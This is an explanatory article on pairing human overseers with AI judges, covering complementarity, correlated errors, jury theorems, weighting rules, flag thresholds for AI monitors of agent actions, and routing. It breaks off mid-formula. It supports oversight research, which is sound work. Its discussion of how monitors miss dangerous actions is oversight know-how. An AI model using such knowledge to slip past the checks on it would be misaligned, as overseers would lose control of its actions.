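# When Pairing Human Overseers with AI Judgment Reduces Errors

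## What counts as an improvement when a human and an AI judge together?

Overseeing an AI system means checking its output, such as whether an answer is true, whether a piece of code works, or whether an agent's next action is safe. Developers rely on these checks to train and evaluate models and to monitor them in use. People have done much of this work, and it gets harder as the outputs grow longer and more technical. One response is to pair the human overseer with an AI that judges the same output, in the hope that each will catch errors the other misses.

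Suppose a chatbot's answer states the year a treaty took effect. A human reviewer looks it up and marks the sentence accurate or inaccurate, while an AI fact-checker runs its own searches and gives its own verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) set up this situation at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The reviewers were online workers, and the AI rater searched the web for evidence. The researchers treated high-quality human ratings as the correct answers.

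A human reviewer and an AI fact-checker can work together through assistance or hybridisation. In assistance, the reviewer sees some of the AI's output, such as its search results or its reasoning and verdict, before making the final decision. In hybridisation, the two judge separately and a rule combines their verdicts or chooses between them. Routing is a form of hybridisation in which the rule sends each item to one judge or the other. Jain and colleagues routed sentences by the AI's confidence. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, measured the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority, and gave the sentence to humans if that share was 62% or less. They also tried combining routing with assistance by showing AI evidence to the people who judged those sentences.

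Hybridisation leaves the human's errors unchanged, while assistance can change them for better or worse. Nobody can therefore predict how well an assisted reviewer will do just from how well the reviewer and the AI each do alone.

### Better than the human, or better than both

A study shows augmentation if reviewers make fewer errors with an AI assistant than without one. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, is the stronger result that the pair makes fewer errors than either the human or the AI alone. To show complementarity, researchers also have to test the AI alone.

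Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, illustrate the difference between outperforming people alone and outperforming the better of the two with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. That is 14 points of augmentation, but the AI alone made fewer errors than the team. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, nine points above people alone. The result for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code, resembles the one for hotel reviews. Jain and colleagues note that it outperformed individual humans, but that the human-AI team did no better than the AI alone.

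Most experiments can only establish augmentation, because they leave out the AI-alone condition. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 effect sizes that compare a human-AI combination with humans alone. Only 171 of them, about 9%, also have a score for the AI alone. On average, the combinations outperformed humans alone, but in that subset they did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

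Augmentation is still the right target when law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone. It is also the right target when the outcome is what a person learns, because an AI-alone score would then make no sense, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity as a team loss (a measure of error) below the lower of the two solo losses. This guarantees less than the word suggests because the standard is relative. Two judges who are each right 40% of the time meet it if they are right 45% of the time together. Researchers can check it only once they know the correct answers. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the hours of human work it took.

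### The four-cell table

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of items and the human on 80%. What the pair could achieve also depends on how often they are wrong on the same items. Each item falls into one of four cells: both are right, only the AI is right, only the human is right, or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the items are distributed as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
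| **Human right** | both right: 72% | only the human right: 8% |
| **Human wrong** | only the AI right: 18% | both wrong: 2% |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases where only the human is right the "opportunity", because switching from the AI's verdict to the human's corrects an error. It calls the share where only the AI is right the "risk", because the same switch replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one. An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the correct verdict whenever either judge has it. It is wrong only when both judges are wrong, so its accuracy here is 98%.

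The oracle's lead over the more accurate member always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here is 8 points. The AI's accuracy is "both right" plus the risk, and the human's is "both right" plus the opportunity. The oracle's accuracy is the sum of all three, so it beats the AI by the opportunity and the human by the risk.

That ceiling applies only to choosing between two verdicts. When a question has more than two possible answers, a human and an AI that exchange information may settle on one that neither had proposed, and Ferrario and colleagues' definition allows for this.

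Multiplying 10% by 20% to get the 2% in the last cell assumes independence. The usual formal assumption is conditional independence, which means that if you already know the true answer, learning one judge's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. The true answer has to be held fixed because two competent judges will agree most of the time simply by both being right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use conditional independence as their baseline for judges who do not see each other's output, but add that many real deployments may violate it.

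Even if the two judges err independently among flawed items and among sound ones, they can be wrong together more often than their overall error rates suggest. Suppose half the items are flawed. The AI errs on 18% of the flawed items and 2% of the sound ones, and the human on 35% and 5%. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 80%, so multiplying their overall error rates gives 2% as the share of items both get wrong. The actual share is 3.2%, because both err more often on flawed items. The multiplication is correct only if at least one judge errs equally often on flawed and sound items.

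The phi coefficient puts a number on this overlap. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, here "the AI erred" and "the human erred". With error rates a for the AI and h for the human,

phi = (share both wrong − a × h) / √(a(1 − a) × h(1 − h)).

A phi of 0 means that the judges err together as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. If phi is 0.4, the excess over chance is 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 × 0.12, or 4.8 percentage points. Adding the 2% expected by chance, both judges are wrong on 6.8% of items. The AI errs on 10%, so the human alone is right on 3.2%, and the oracle's accuracy falls to 93.2%. Shi and colleagues measured a phi of 0.41 between human committees and AI models, so 0.4 is not a pessimistic assumption.

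| phi | Both wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 (lowest possible) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 18% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| 0.67 (highest possible) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Phi cannot reach 1 in this example because the human errs twice as often as the AI. Its maximum is 0.67, where the human also makes every error the AI makes and so cannot correct any of them.

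Phi is one measure among many. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, examined ten statistics for how differently classifiers err, including the correlation and the "double fault" (the share of items both get wrong), and observed that diversity has no generally accepted formal definition. All four cells are worth reporting, because the same phi can correspond to different opportunities. If both judges were right on 80% of items, the same phi of 0.4 would leave an opportunity of 9.6%, three times as large as in the example.

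### From room for a gain to an actual gain

No real team has an oracle. Consider a team that starts from the AI's verdict and departs from it only when the human disagrees. Where the two agree, the team's verdict is the AI's. Where they disagree and the team stays with the AI, nothing changes either. The score moves only when the team sides with the human: up if the AI was wrong and the human right, down if the AI was right. Adding up over all items gives

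team accuracy − AI accuracy = AI errors corrected − correct AI verdicts overturned,

with both terms as shares of all items. The first can never exceed the opportunity, nor the second the risk. When the AI is the better member, a team of this kind achieves complementarity exactly when its corrections outnumber its mistaken overrulings, as Campagner and colleagues prove. When the human is the better member, the same holds with the roles swapped.

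In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80%. If their errors are independent, a team that always sides with the human starts from the AI's 90%, gains 8 points and loses 18, ending at 80%. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 85%. A more skilled team might side with the human in 60% of the disagreements where the human is right and 20% of those where the human is wrong. It would correct the AI's errors in 4.8% of all cases and overturn its correct answers in 3.6%, scoring 91.2%, a small gain over the AI alone. If the errors are correlated (phi = 0.4), a team with the same skill corrects 1.9% and overturns 2.6%, scoring 89.3%, which is worse than the AI alone. With independent errors, the team matches the AI if it is 2.25 times as likely to side with the human when the human is right as when the human is wrong. At phi = 0.4, that ratio rises to about 4.1.

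In one of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, radiologists diagnosed knee lesions from MRI scans, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. Over 1,548 decisions, they kept their own diagnosis against the AI's advice correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. The simple identity leaves out 12 decisions. In 11 of them, the radiologists abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared, and in the other they reached the right diagnosis after both had been wrong. Overall, they made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone would have made. Their final accuracy was 77%, against 76% for the radiologists unaided and 80% for the AI, so this was augmentation without complementarity. Complementarity failed in this way in four of the seven clinical datasets. In all four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, in one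 case by only 350 to 336.

No rule can guarantee a gain wherever the two judges' errors differ if it uses only their stated probabilities. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that each judge is calibrated, meaning that when a judge gives items a 90% chance of being flawed, 90% of them are. It proves that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate judge. The only rules that avoid this follow the same judge every time, except where the other is completely certain.

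A made-up case with 15 items shows how this can happen. Both judges give a 90% chance of a flaw on nine items, all of which are flawed. Both give 40% on four items, two of which are flawed. The last two items are sound. The AI gives 90% on one and 40% on the other, and the human gives the reverse. Both judges are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 12 items. Opportunity and risk are one item each, so an oracle that always picked the right judge when they disagreed would get 13. A rule that follows the more confident judge picks the wrong judge both times and gets 11.

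The team still needs to know how often the AI is right when it says 90% *and* the human says 40%, which neither judge's own track record shows. The team has to learn this from cases where both judged and someone later established the truth, or it has to know that the judges err independently. When the judges make different errors, combining their judgments can produce a gain but doesn't guarantee one. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the routing rules achieved little of the possible gain.

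### When errors have different costs

So far, every error has counted equally. In oversight, though, a missed danger and a false alarm seldom do equal harm, and dangers are often rare, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. An overseer who approved everything would be 98% accurate but miss all 20. An AI monitor that misses 10 of the dangerous actions and blocks 20 harmless ones is 97% accurate. Adding a human reviewer catches 8 of the 10 misses but blocks another 30 harmless actions, which lowers accuracy to 94.8%. If one missed danger is as harmful as 50 false alarms, however, the reviewer reduces total harm from the equivalent of 520 false alarms to 150. Adding the reviewer reduces total harm whenever a missed danger is more than 3.75 times as harmful as a false alarm.

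The definitions still apply when some errors are more serious than others. Ferrario and colleagues note that complementarity can be measured by utility instead of accuracy. In the accounting identity, each correction and each mistaken overruling is weighted by the seriousness of the error it prevents or introduces.

Shi and colleagues compared how people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, the humans refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that the humans accepted. The humans also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that they accepted. Siding with the humans in all these disagreements would catch 46 more unsafe tasks than relying on Sonnet alone, but would also refuse 14 more safe ones. That is an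 improvement unless refusing a safe task is more than about three times as bad as accepting an unsafe one.

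## What do jury theorems say about a panel of two?

The mathematics of pooling verdicts dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet asked how often a jury reaches the right verdict by majority vote. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to rule out ties), and accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

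Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of items and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. For n voters, the formula adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Five voters at 70% reach 83.7%. At 80% each, 13 voters pass 99%, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, point out. If voters are right less than half the time, numbers make things worse: three voters at 40% produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

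The three voters gain accuracy over a single voter only on the 63% of items where they split two to one. On those items, the majority is right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for a voter picked at random. On the remaining items all three agree, so the majority's verdict is the same as each voter's own. A pair cannot gain accuracy this way, because two voters who disagree have no majority.

### Voters who err together

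Voters can violate the independence assumption without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot or noisy room as causes that make people right or wrong together.

In some models, Condorcet's conclusion still holds if votes are only weakly dependent. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, studied groups with an opinion leader, whose verdict each of the others copies with some fixed probability. Suppose every member, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, and the others copy the leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the time, so the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong too. A large group is therefore right about as often as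 its leader, 60% of the time. Grofman and colleagues use this case to show how little copying it takes to remove the benefit of a larger group. If the others copy less than one time in six, each of them is still right more than half the time when the leader is wrong, and the group's accuracy still approaches 100% as it grows.

Ladha (1992) modeled the correlations between pairs of voters instead of assuming a leader. In his model, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the average correlation is small enough. Positive correlation mostly means that the group needs more voters to reach a given accuracy.

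Negative correlation between voters' errors can make a group more accurate. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) imagine three voters. One is sure to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability r. If r is 90%, each voter is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of three independent voters at 60% would be right 64.8% of the time, but a majority of these three is right 81% of the time, because their errors tend to fall on different items. A unanimous verdict from them is always wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and reverse a unanimous one, which is right 82% of the time.

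### When everyone sees the same evidence

Many real panels judge from a single body of evidence, as a human and an AI do when they both assess an agent's conduct from the same log. Sharing evidence changes Condorcet's conclusion as well as how quickly the majority's accuracy approaches its limit. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, but none can find out that the wind carried it there. Similarly, if you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The jurors' votes are therefore not independent, even conditional on whether the defendant is actually guilty.

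In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Each juror independently has a better-than-even chance of interpreting that evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to match the ideal interpretation, but that interpretation is wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

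Two made-up panels show how much depends on the source of the errors. In both, each juror is right 70% of the time.

| | Evidence misleads | Juror misreads it | One juror | Three jurors | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor evidence, good readers | 25% | 10% | 70% | 73.6% | 75% |
| Good evidence, poor readers | 10% | 25% | 70% | 77.5% | 90% |
| Condorcet's assumptions | – | – | 70% | 78.4% | 100% |

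Extra judges correct misreadings. Against misleading evidence they are useless, and the remedy is for someone to look at something else.

When judges share evidence, their agreement is also a weaker sign that they are right. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are right 84% of the time when they agree, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Two jurors who share poor evidence but read it well are right 74% of the time when they agree, hardly more often than one juror alone. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the odds that ten unanimous jurors are right would be more than 4,000 to 1, but with the poor evidence, no number of unanimous jurors can justify more than 75% confidence. Dietrich and List conclude that even a ten-million-member jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

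If the theorem requires votes to be independent only given the evidence, Dietrich and List's jurors meet that condition but not the competence assumption, because each juror is wrong more often than right when the evidence is misleading. In the first panel, a single juror is right in 10% of the misleading cases and a majority of three in 2.8%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, since holding more shared influences fixed to make the votes independent also produces more situations in which the voters do worse than chance.

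### How many judges is a correlated panel worth?

Overseers often give a score or probability instead of a yes or no, and a team can average those. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent estimates is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

To find that number, suppose that each of n estimates has error variance s² (the average squared error, if the estimates are right on average) and that any two errors have correlation r. The mean of the n estimates then has error variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The mean of m independent estimates has error variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, in the form in which *Why Are Experts Correlated?* states it:

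m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 2 judges | 3 judges | 10 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.4, ten judges are about as accurate as two independent ones, and a hundred more would add the equivalent of less than half an independent judge. The formula applies to averaged estimates. It is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, because the accuracy of a majority depends on more than the correlation between pairs of judges.

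A pair does gain from averaging numerical estimates, because one may be too high and the other too low, so their errors partly cancel. Averaging two equally good estimates halves the error variance if their errors are independent, and still reduces it by 30% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. When one judge is better and the errors are independent, the plain average beats that judge as long as the other's error variance is less than three times as large. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is about 1.9 times. A yes and a no have no midpoint, although a pair whose members also state their confidence has more information to use.

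### Why two votes are no better than one

If two judges settle their disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right whenever both are right and in half of the cases where only one is. Its accuracy is therefore (p₁ + p₂)/2, the mean of the two judges' accuracies. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) derives this result assuming independence, but it holds for any correlation. If the judges' errors overlap less, they are both right less often and disagree more often, and the two effects cancel exactly. For example, if each judge is right 70% of the time, the pair is also right 70% of the time, whether the judges make the same mistakes or entirely different ones.

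A better rule would give the more accurate judge more weight. Suppose that half of all items are flawed, and that the AI is right 90% of the time and the human 80% of the time, on flawed and sound items alike. If the AI calls an item flawed, the odds of a flaw rise from even to 9 to 1. If the human then calls it sound, the odds are divided by 4, because the human is four times as likely to be right as wrong. The odds of a flaw are now 9 to 4, so the AI is right in 69% of such disagreements.

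For any number of independent voters, the same reasoning multiplies together the odds p/(1 − p) of everyone on each side and picks the side with the larger product. Adding logarithms comes to the same thing as multiplying odds, so each voter gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the side with the greater total weight wins. Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman showed that no other way of combining independent votes is right more often, if the two options are equally likely beforehand and the two kinds of error are equally bad. A voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy and stays the same in any group.

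The AI's weight here is 2.20 and the human's is 1.39. With only two voters, the one with more weight wins every disagreement, so the best rule is to always follow the more accurate member. The pair scores 90%, short of the 98% an oracle would reach.

Less correlated errors would not change this. The more accurate member, here the AI, is always right in more of the disagreements, so with no information beyond the disagreement itself, the pair can do no better than follow the AI.

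The human's verdict never changes the outcome, but it helps the team locate most of its errors. The human and the AI agree on 74% of items, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. On the other 26%, following the AI is right only 69% of the time. This too depends on how much their errors overlap. At a phi of 0.4, they are right 92% of the time when they agree, which is barely more than the AI alone.

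### What a third judge adds

A team could send that 26% of items to a third judge and accept the third judge's verdict. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third judge reviews only about a quarter of the items. Suppose the third judge is another human who is right 80% of the time, independently of the first two. The team is then right on the 72% of items where the first two were both right and on 80% of the 26% where they disagreed, for a total of 72% + 20.8% = 92.8%, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

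If the second human is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 87.6%, and the team would do better to ignore both humans and follow the AI. The AI is right in 69% of the disagreements, so consulting a third judge helps only if that judge is right more often than that. Two humans at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to outvote the AI at 2.20, but humans at 80% and 60% have a combined weight of only 1.79. More generally, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan state that majority rule among three judges beats the best judge alone if the weights of any two add up to more than the third's.

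A new judge can therefore help even if they are less accurate than the present one. Someone who is right 70% of the time does better by taking a majority vote with two colleagues who are right 65% and 60% of the time, whose combined weight is just enough. The panel's average accuracy falls to 65%, but its majority is right 71.9% of the time. With colleagues at 60% and 55%, the best judge should decide alone.

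In larger groups, weak judges are useful for breaking ties between strong ones. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one strong voter alone. The best rule follows the two strong voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, and it is right 92.7% of the time.

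As the AI improves, its human colleagues must be much more accurate to help. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the first human 80%, the AI is right in 96% of their disagreements. A third judge who is right less often than that in those disagreements makes the team worse. Letting two equally accurate humans outvote an AI that is right 90% of the time improves accuracy if each human is right more than 75% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, each human has to be right about 91% of the time.

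All of these figures assume independent errors, and correlation can change them substantially. Suppose the AI still errs independently at 90%, but the two humans at 80% tend to make the same mistakes. When the first human wrongly disagrees with the AI, the second is more likely to side with the first. The majority's accuracy is 92.8% minus 12.8 points times the phi between the humans' errors, so its advantage over the AI is gone once phi reaches 0.22. At a phi of 1, the humans are in effect one judge with two votes, and the panel's accuracy falls to 80%. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a group of correlated voters as a single bloc, with a weight based on how often the bloc is right. Treating the two humans this way reduces the panel of three to a panel of two.

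A third judge also helps us estimate how accurate the others are when there is no answer key. Two judges who agree on 74% of items might be 90% and 80% accurate, or the reverse, or both about 85% accurate. With three or more judges, we can compare each one with the majority. Grofman and colleagues report that how often a voter sides with the majority, minus one half, is a fair approximation to the voter's optimal weight. This again requires independence, because judges who make the same mistakes agree often and so look more accurate than they are.

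### When either may flag, and when both must

A missed danger and a false alarm seldom do equal harm, so a team may decide to stop an AI agent's action if *either* judge flags it, or only if *both* do. Unlike the log-odds weights for the pair, these rules take into account which of the two judges raised the alarm.

Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and flags 5% of safe ones, while a human reviewer misses 20% and flags 10%. Suppose also that their errors are independent among dangerous actions and among safe ones. If one flag is enough to stop an action, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it, which happens 10% × 20% = 2% of the time. A safe action gets through only when neither flags it, which happens 95% × 90% = 85.5% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 14.5%. If both must flag an action to stop it, false alarms fall to 5% × 10% = 0.5%, but misses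 rise to 1 − (90% × 80%) = 28%.

Applied to 2,000 actions, of which 200 are dangerous, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Follow the human | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Either may flag | 4 | 261 | 265 |
| Both must flag | 56 | 9 | 65 |

Compared with following the AI, "either may flag" also acts on alarms that only the human raises. This catches 16 more dangerous actions but adds 171 false alarms, so it is better if a missed danger is at least 10.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. "Both must flag" ignores alarms that only the AI raises. This avoids 81 false alarms but misses 36 more dangerous actions, so it is better if a missed danger is less than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. Between those ratios, following the AI is better than either rule.

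In the last row of the table, two votes make fewer errors than the better member. This is consistent with the log-odds result, which assumed that both answers were equally likely, because here only one action in ten is dangerous. Requiring the human's agreement removes the alarms that only the AI raises, and when dangers are that rare, most of those alarms are false (81 out of 117). If half of the actions were dangerous, "both must flag" would make nearly twice as many errors as the AI alone.

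Even so, each rule lowers one kind of error by raising the other. "Either may flag" stops everything the AI alone would stop, plus whatever only the human flags, so it can only reduce misses and add false alarms. An AI monitor that outputs a suspicion score can make a similar exchange on its own by flagging at a lower score. A team that adds a human to catch more dangers should therefore compare the pair with the AI alone at both its original threshold and a lower one.

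Correlated errors reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of these rules. If the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors (phi) is 0.4 among dangerous actions and among safe ones, "either may flag" misses 6.8% of dangerous actions instead of 2% and falsely flags 11.9% of safe ones instead of 14.5%. "Both must flag" then makes about 102 errors in the 2,000 actions, up from 65, compared with 110 for the AI alone.

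A majority of three can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the second human has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, the majority misses 7.2% of the dangerous actions and flags 1.9% of the safe ones. Both rates are lower than the AI's own. Grofman and colleagues report the same effect for courtroom juries. Under majority rule, with independent jurors who are right more than half the time, a jury of twelve convicts fewer innocent people and acquits fewer guilty ones than a jury of six.

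## Can confidence tell the pair whom to believe?

When a human and an AI disagree, following the one who is more accurate overall is the best policy only if the pair has no other information. Usually it does, because both can also report how sure they are. If the AI is unsure about an item and the human is sure, the human may be more likely to be right about that item, even if the AI is right more often overall.

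### Two people who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of volunteers two brief displays of six patches each. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person chose the display they thought contained it, and partners who disagreed talked until they settled on an answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, from how sharply their choices changed with the contrast of the odd patch. They then compared the pairs' sensitivity with four predictions, each based on a different assumption about what partners tell each other.

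| What the partners exchange | Highest sensitivity the pair can reach |
|---|---|
| Choices only, settled by a coin toss | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
| Choices only, following whoever has the better record | the larger of s₁ and s₂ |
| Choices and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
| What each saw and how reliable their eyesight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

Only the confidence formula fitted all the results. Partners of similar sensitivity did better together than the better of the two did alone. This gain disappeared when they could share only their choices, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial and so could work out who was more reliable. It remained when they could talk but never learned the correct answers. The gain therefore came from sharing confidence about each case, which knowing a partner's track record did not replace.

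The formula also predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member if the other member is less than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive. Two equally sensitive people reach 1.41 times the sensitivity of either alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is still 6% more sensitive than its better member, but if one is only 30% as sensitive, the pair is 8% less sensitive than its better member. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding noise to one partner's display, and most pairs below the 41% threshold did worse than their better member.

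In the model, a pair can do worse than its better member because each partner's confidence reflects the strength of the evidence relative to that partner's own noise, and the pair gives both reports equal weight. Someone with poor eyesight sometimes mistakes noise for a strong signal, and their partner cannot tell that their confidence is unreliable. A pair that also knew how reliable each partner was could discount that confidence, and in theory would never do worse than its better member.

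### When the more confident judge is wrong

Pairs can achieve the gain without talking. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 people do the same task alone, matched them into 19 pairs on paper, and took the more confident partner's answer on each trial. He first put everyone's ratings on a common scale so that habitually confident people's answers would not always be chosen. The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. *Does interaction matter?* found that choosing the more confident answer is as accurate as discussion when partners are nearly equal in reliability, but less accurate when they are unequal, because unequal partners use discussion to judge how credible each other's confidence is.

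Koriat then used questions that many people get wrong. Participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger. He separated the items that most people got right from those that most got wrong.

| Items | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 80.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
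| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the items that most people got wrong, choosing the more confident member's answer was less accurate than relying on either member alone. Koriat's explanation is that people feel sure when most of the cues that come to mind favor one answer. Since people draw on much the same cues, their confidence tracks how popular an answer is. Popular answers are usually correct, so confidence usually helps. If two people disagree on whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, the more confident one is probably right. But when they disagree on whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is probably wrong, because Sydney is the more popular answer.

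Confidence is also less useful for choosing between two sets of answers when they are strongly correlated. Koriat asked the same people the same questions a week apart and compared each person's more confident answer with their less confident one. On items that most people got right, the more confident answer was right 2.7 percentage points more often. When the two answers came from different people, the gap was 6.6 points. The correlation between answers was 0.63 within one person and 0.02 between two people.

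### Sending the AI's unsure items to a human

Routing applies the same idea to a human and an AI. The team keeps the AI's verdict where the AI is sure and gives the other items to a human. Suppose the AI is sure of 80% of items and is right on 96% of those. On the remaining 20%, it is right 66% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 76.8% + 13.2% = 90%.

If the human is right on 80% of those items, the team's accuracy is 76.8% + 16% = 92.8%. That equals the panel of one AI and two humans described earlier, but here a single human reviews only a fifth of the items. If the human is right on only 62% of them, the total is 76.8% + 12.4% = 89.2%, and the team would have done better to leave everything to the AI. In general,

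change in accuracy = share of items routed × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items).

The formula does not include the human's overall accuracy. A human who is right on 62% of the routed items could be right on 80% of all items if they are right on 84.5% of the items the AI keeps. Someone who tested that person on a random sample of items would expect a gain of 2.8 points, but the actual result would be a loss of 0.8.

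The ideal rule sends an item to the human whenever the human is more likely than the AI to judge it correctly. Researchers call trying to train a system to do this *learning to defer*. The system has one model that judges items and another, the rejector, that decides whether that model or the human should judge each one. The rejector learns from past items for which both the human's verdict and the correct answer are known. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), an algorithm learned which of three groups of human labelers to consult on which images. It was more accurate than a fixed rule that consulted a random group whenever the AI's confidence fell below 50%.

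A rejector can do better than a confidence cutoff because it can use the human's strengths as well as the AI's confidence. Suppose the human who scores 62% on the unsure items is right on 84% of one half of them and 40% of the other. Routing only the first half to the human gives an overall accuracy of 76.8% + 8.4% + 6.6% = 91.8%, which turns the loss into a gain.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works only if the rejector can estimate the human's and the system's accuracy precisely enough to identify the cases where each is more accurate. Estimating this becomes harder as the human's expertise grows, and impossible when the human relies on information that the system cannot observe, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. Yet such information is one of the best reasons to consult a human.

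Routing also discards the verdict of whoever does not get the item. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the human and the AI each hold one piece of information and are each right half the time. Any division of the items between them leaves accuracy at 50%, while a predictor that received both pieces would do better. For instance, if an agent's action is safe only when an entry in its log matches an entry in a record that only the human can see, neither the human nor the AI can judge the action alone.

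### How similar do the two judges have to be?

A team that records both judges' confidence can weigh one against the other on every item. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much this could achieve. In their model, each judge has an internal score for every possible answer, which tends to be higher for the correct one. The human's and the AI's scores for the same answer follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each is bell-shaped and the two can be correlated even when the correct answer is held fixed. This latent correlation, ρ, is positive if the human tends to be unusually confident in an answer when the AI is too.

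Let d be a judge's ability, measured as the gap between the average score of correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations. If the team combines the scores in the best possible way, the pair's ability is

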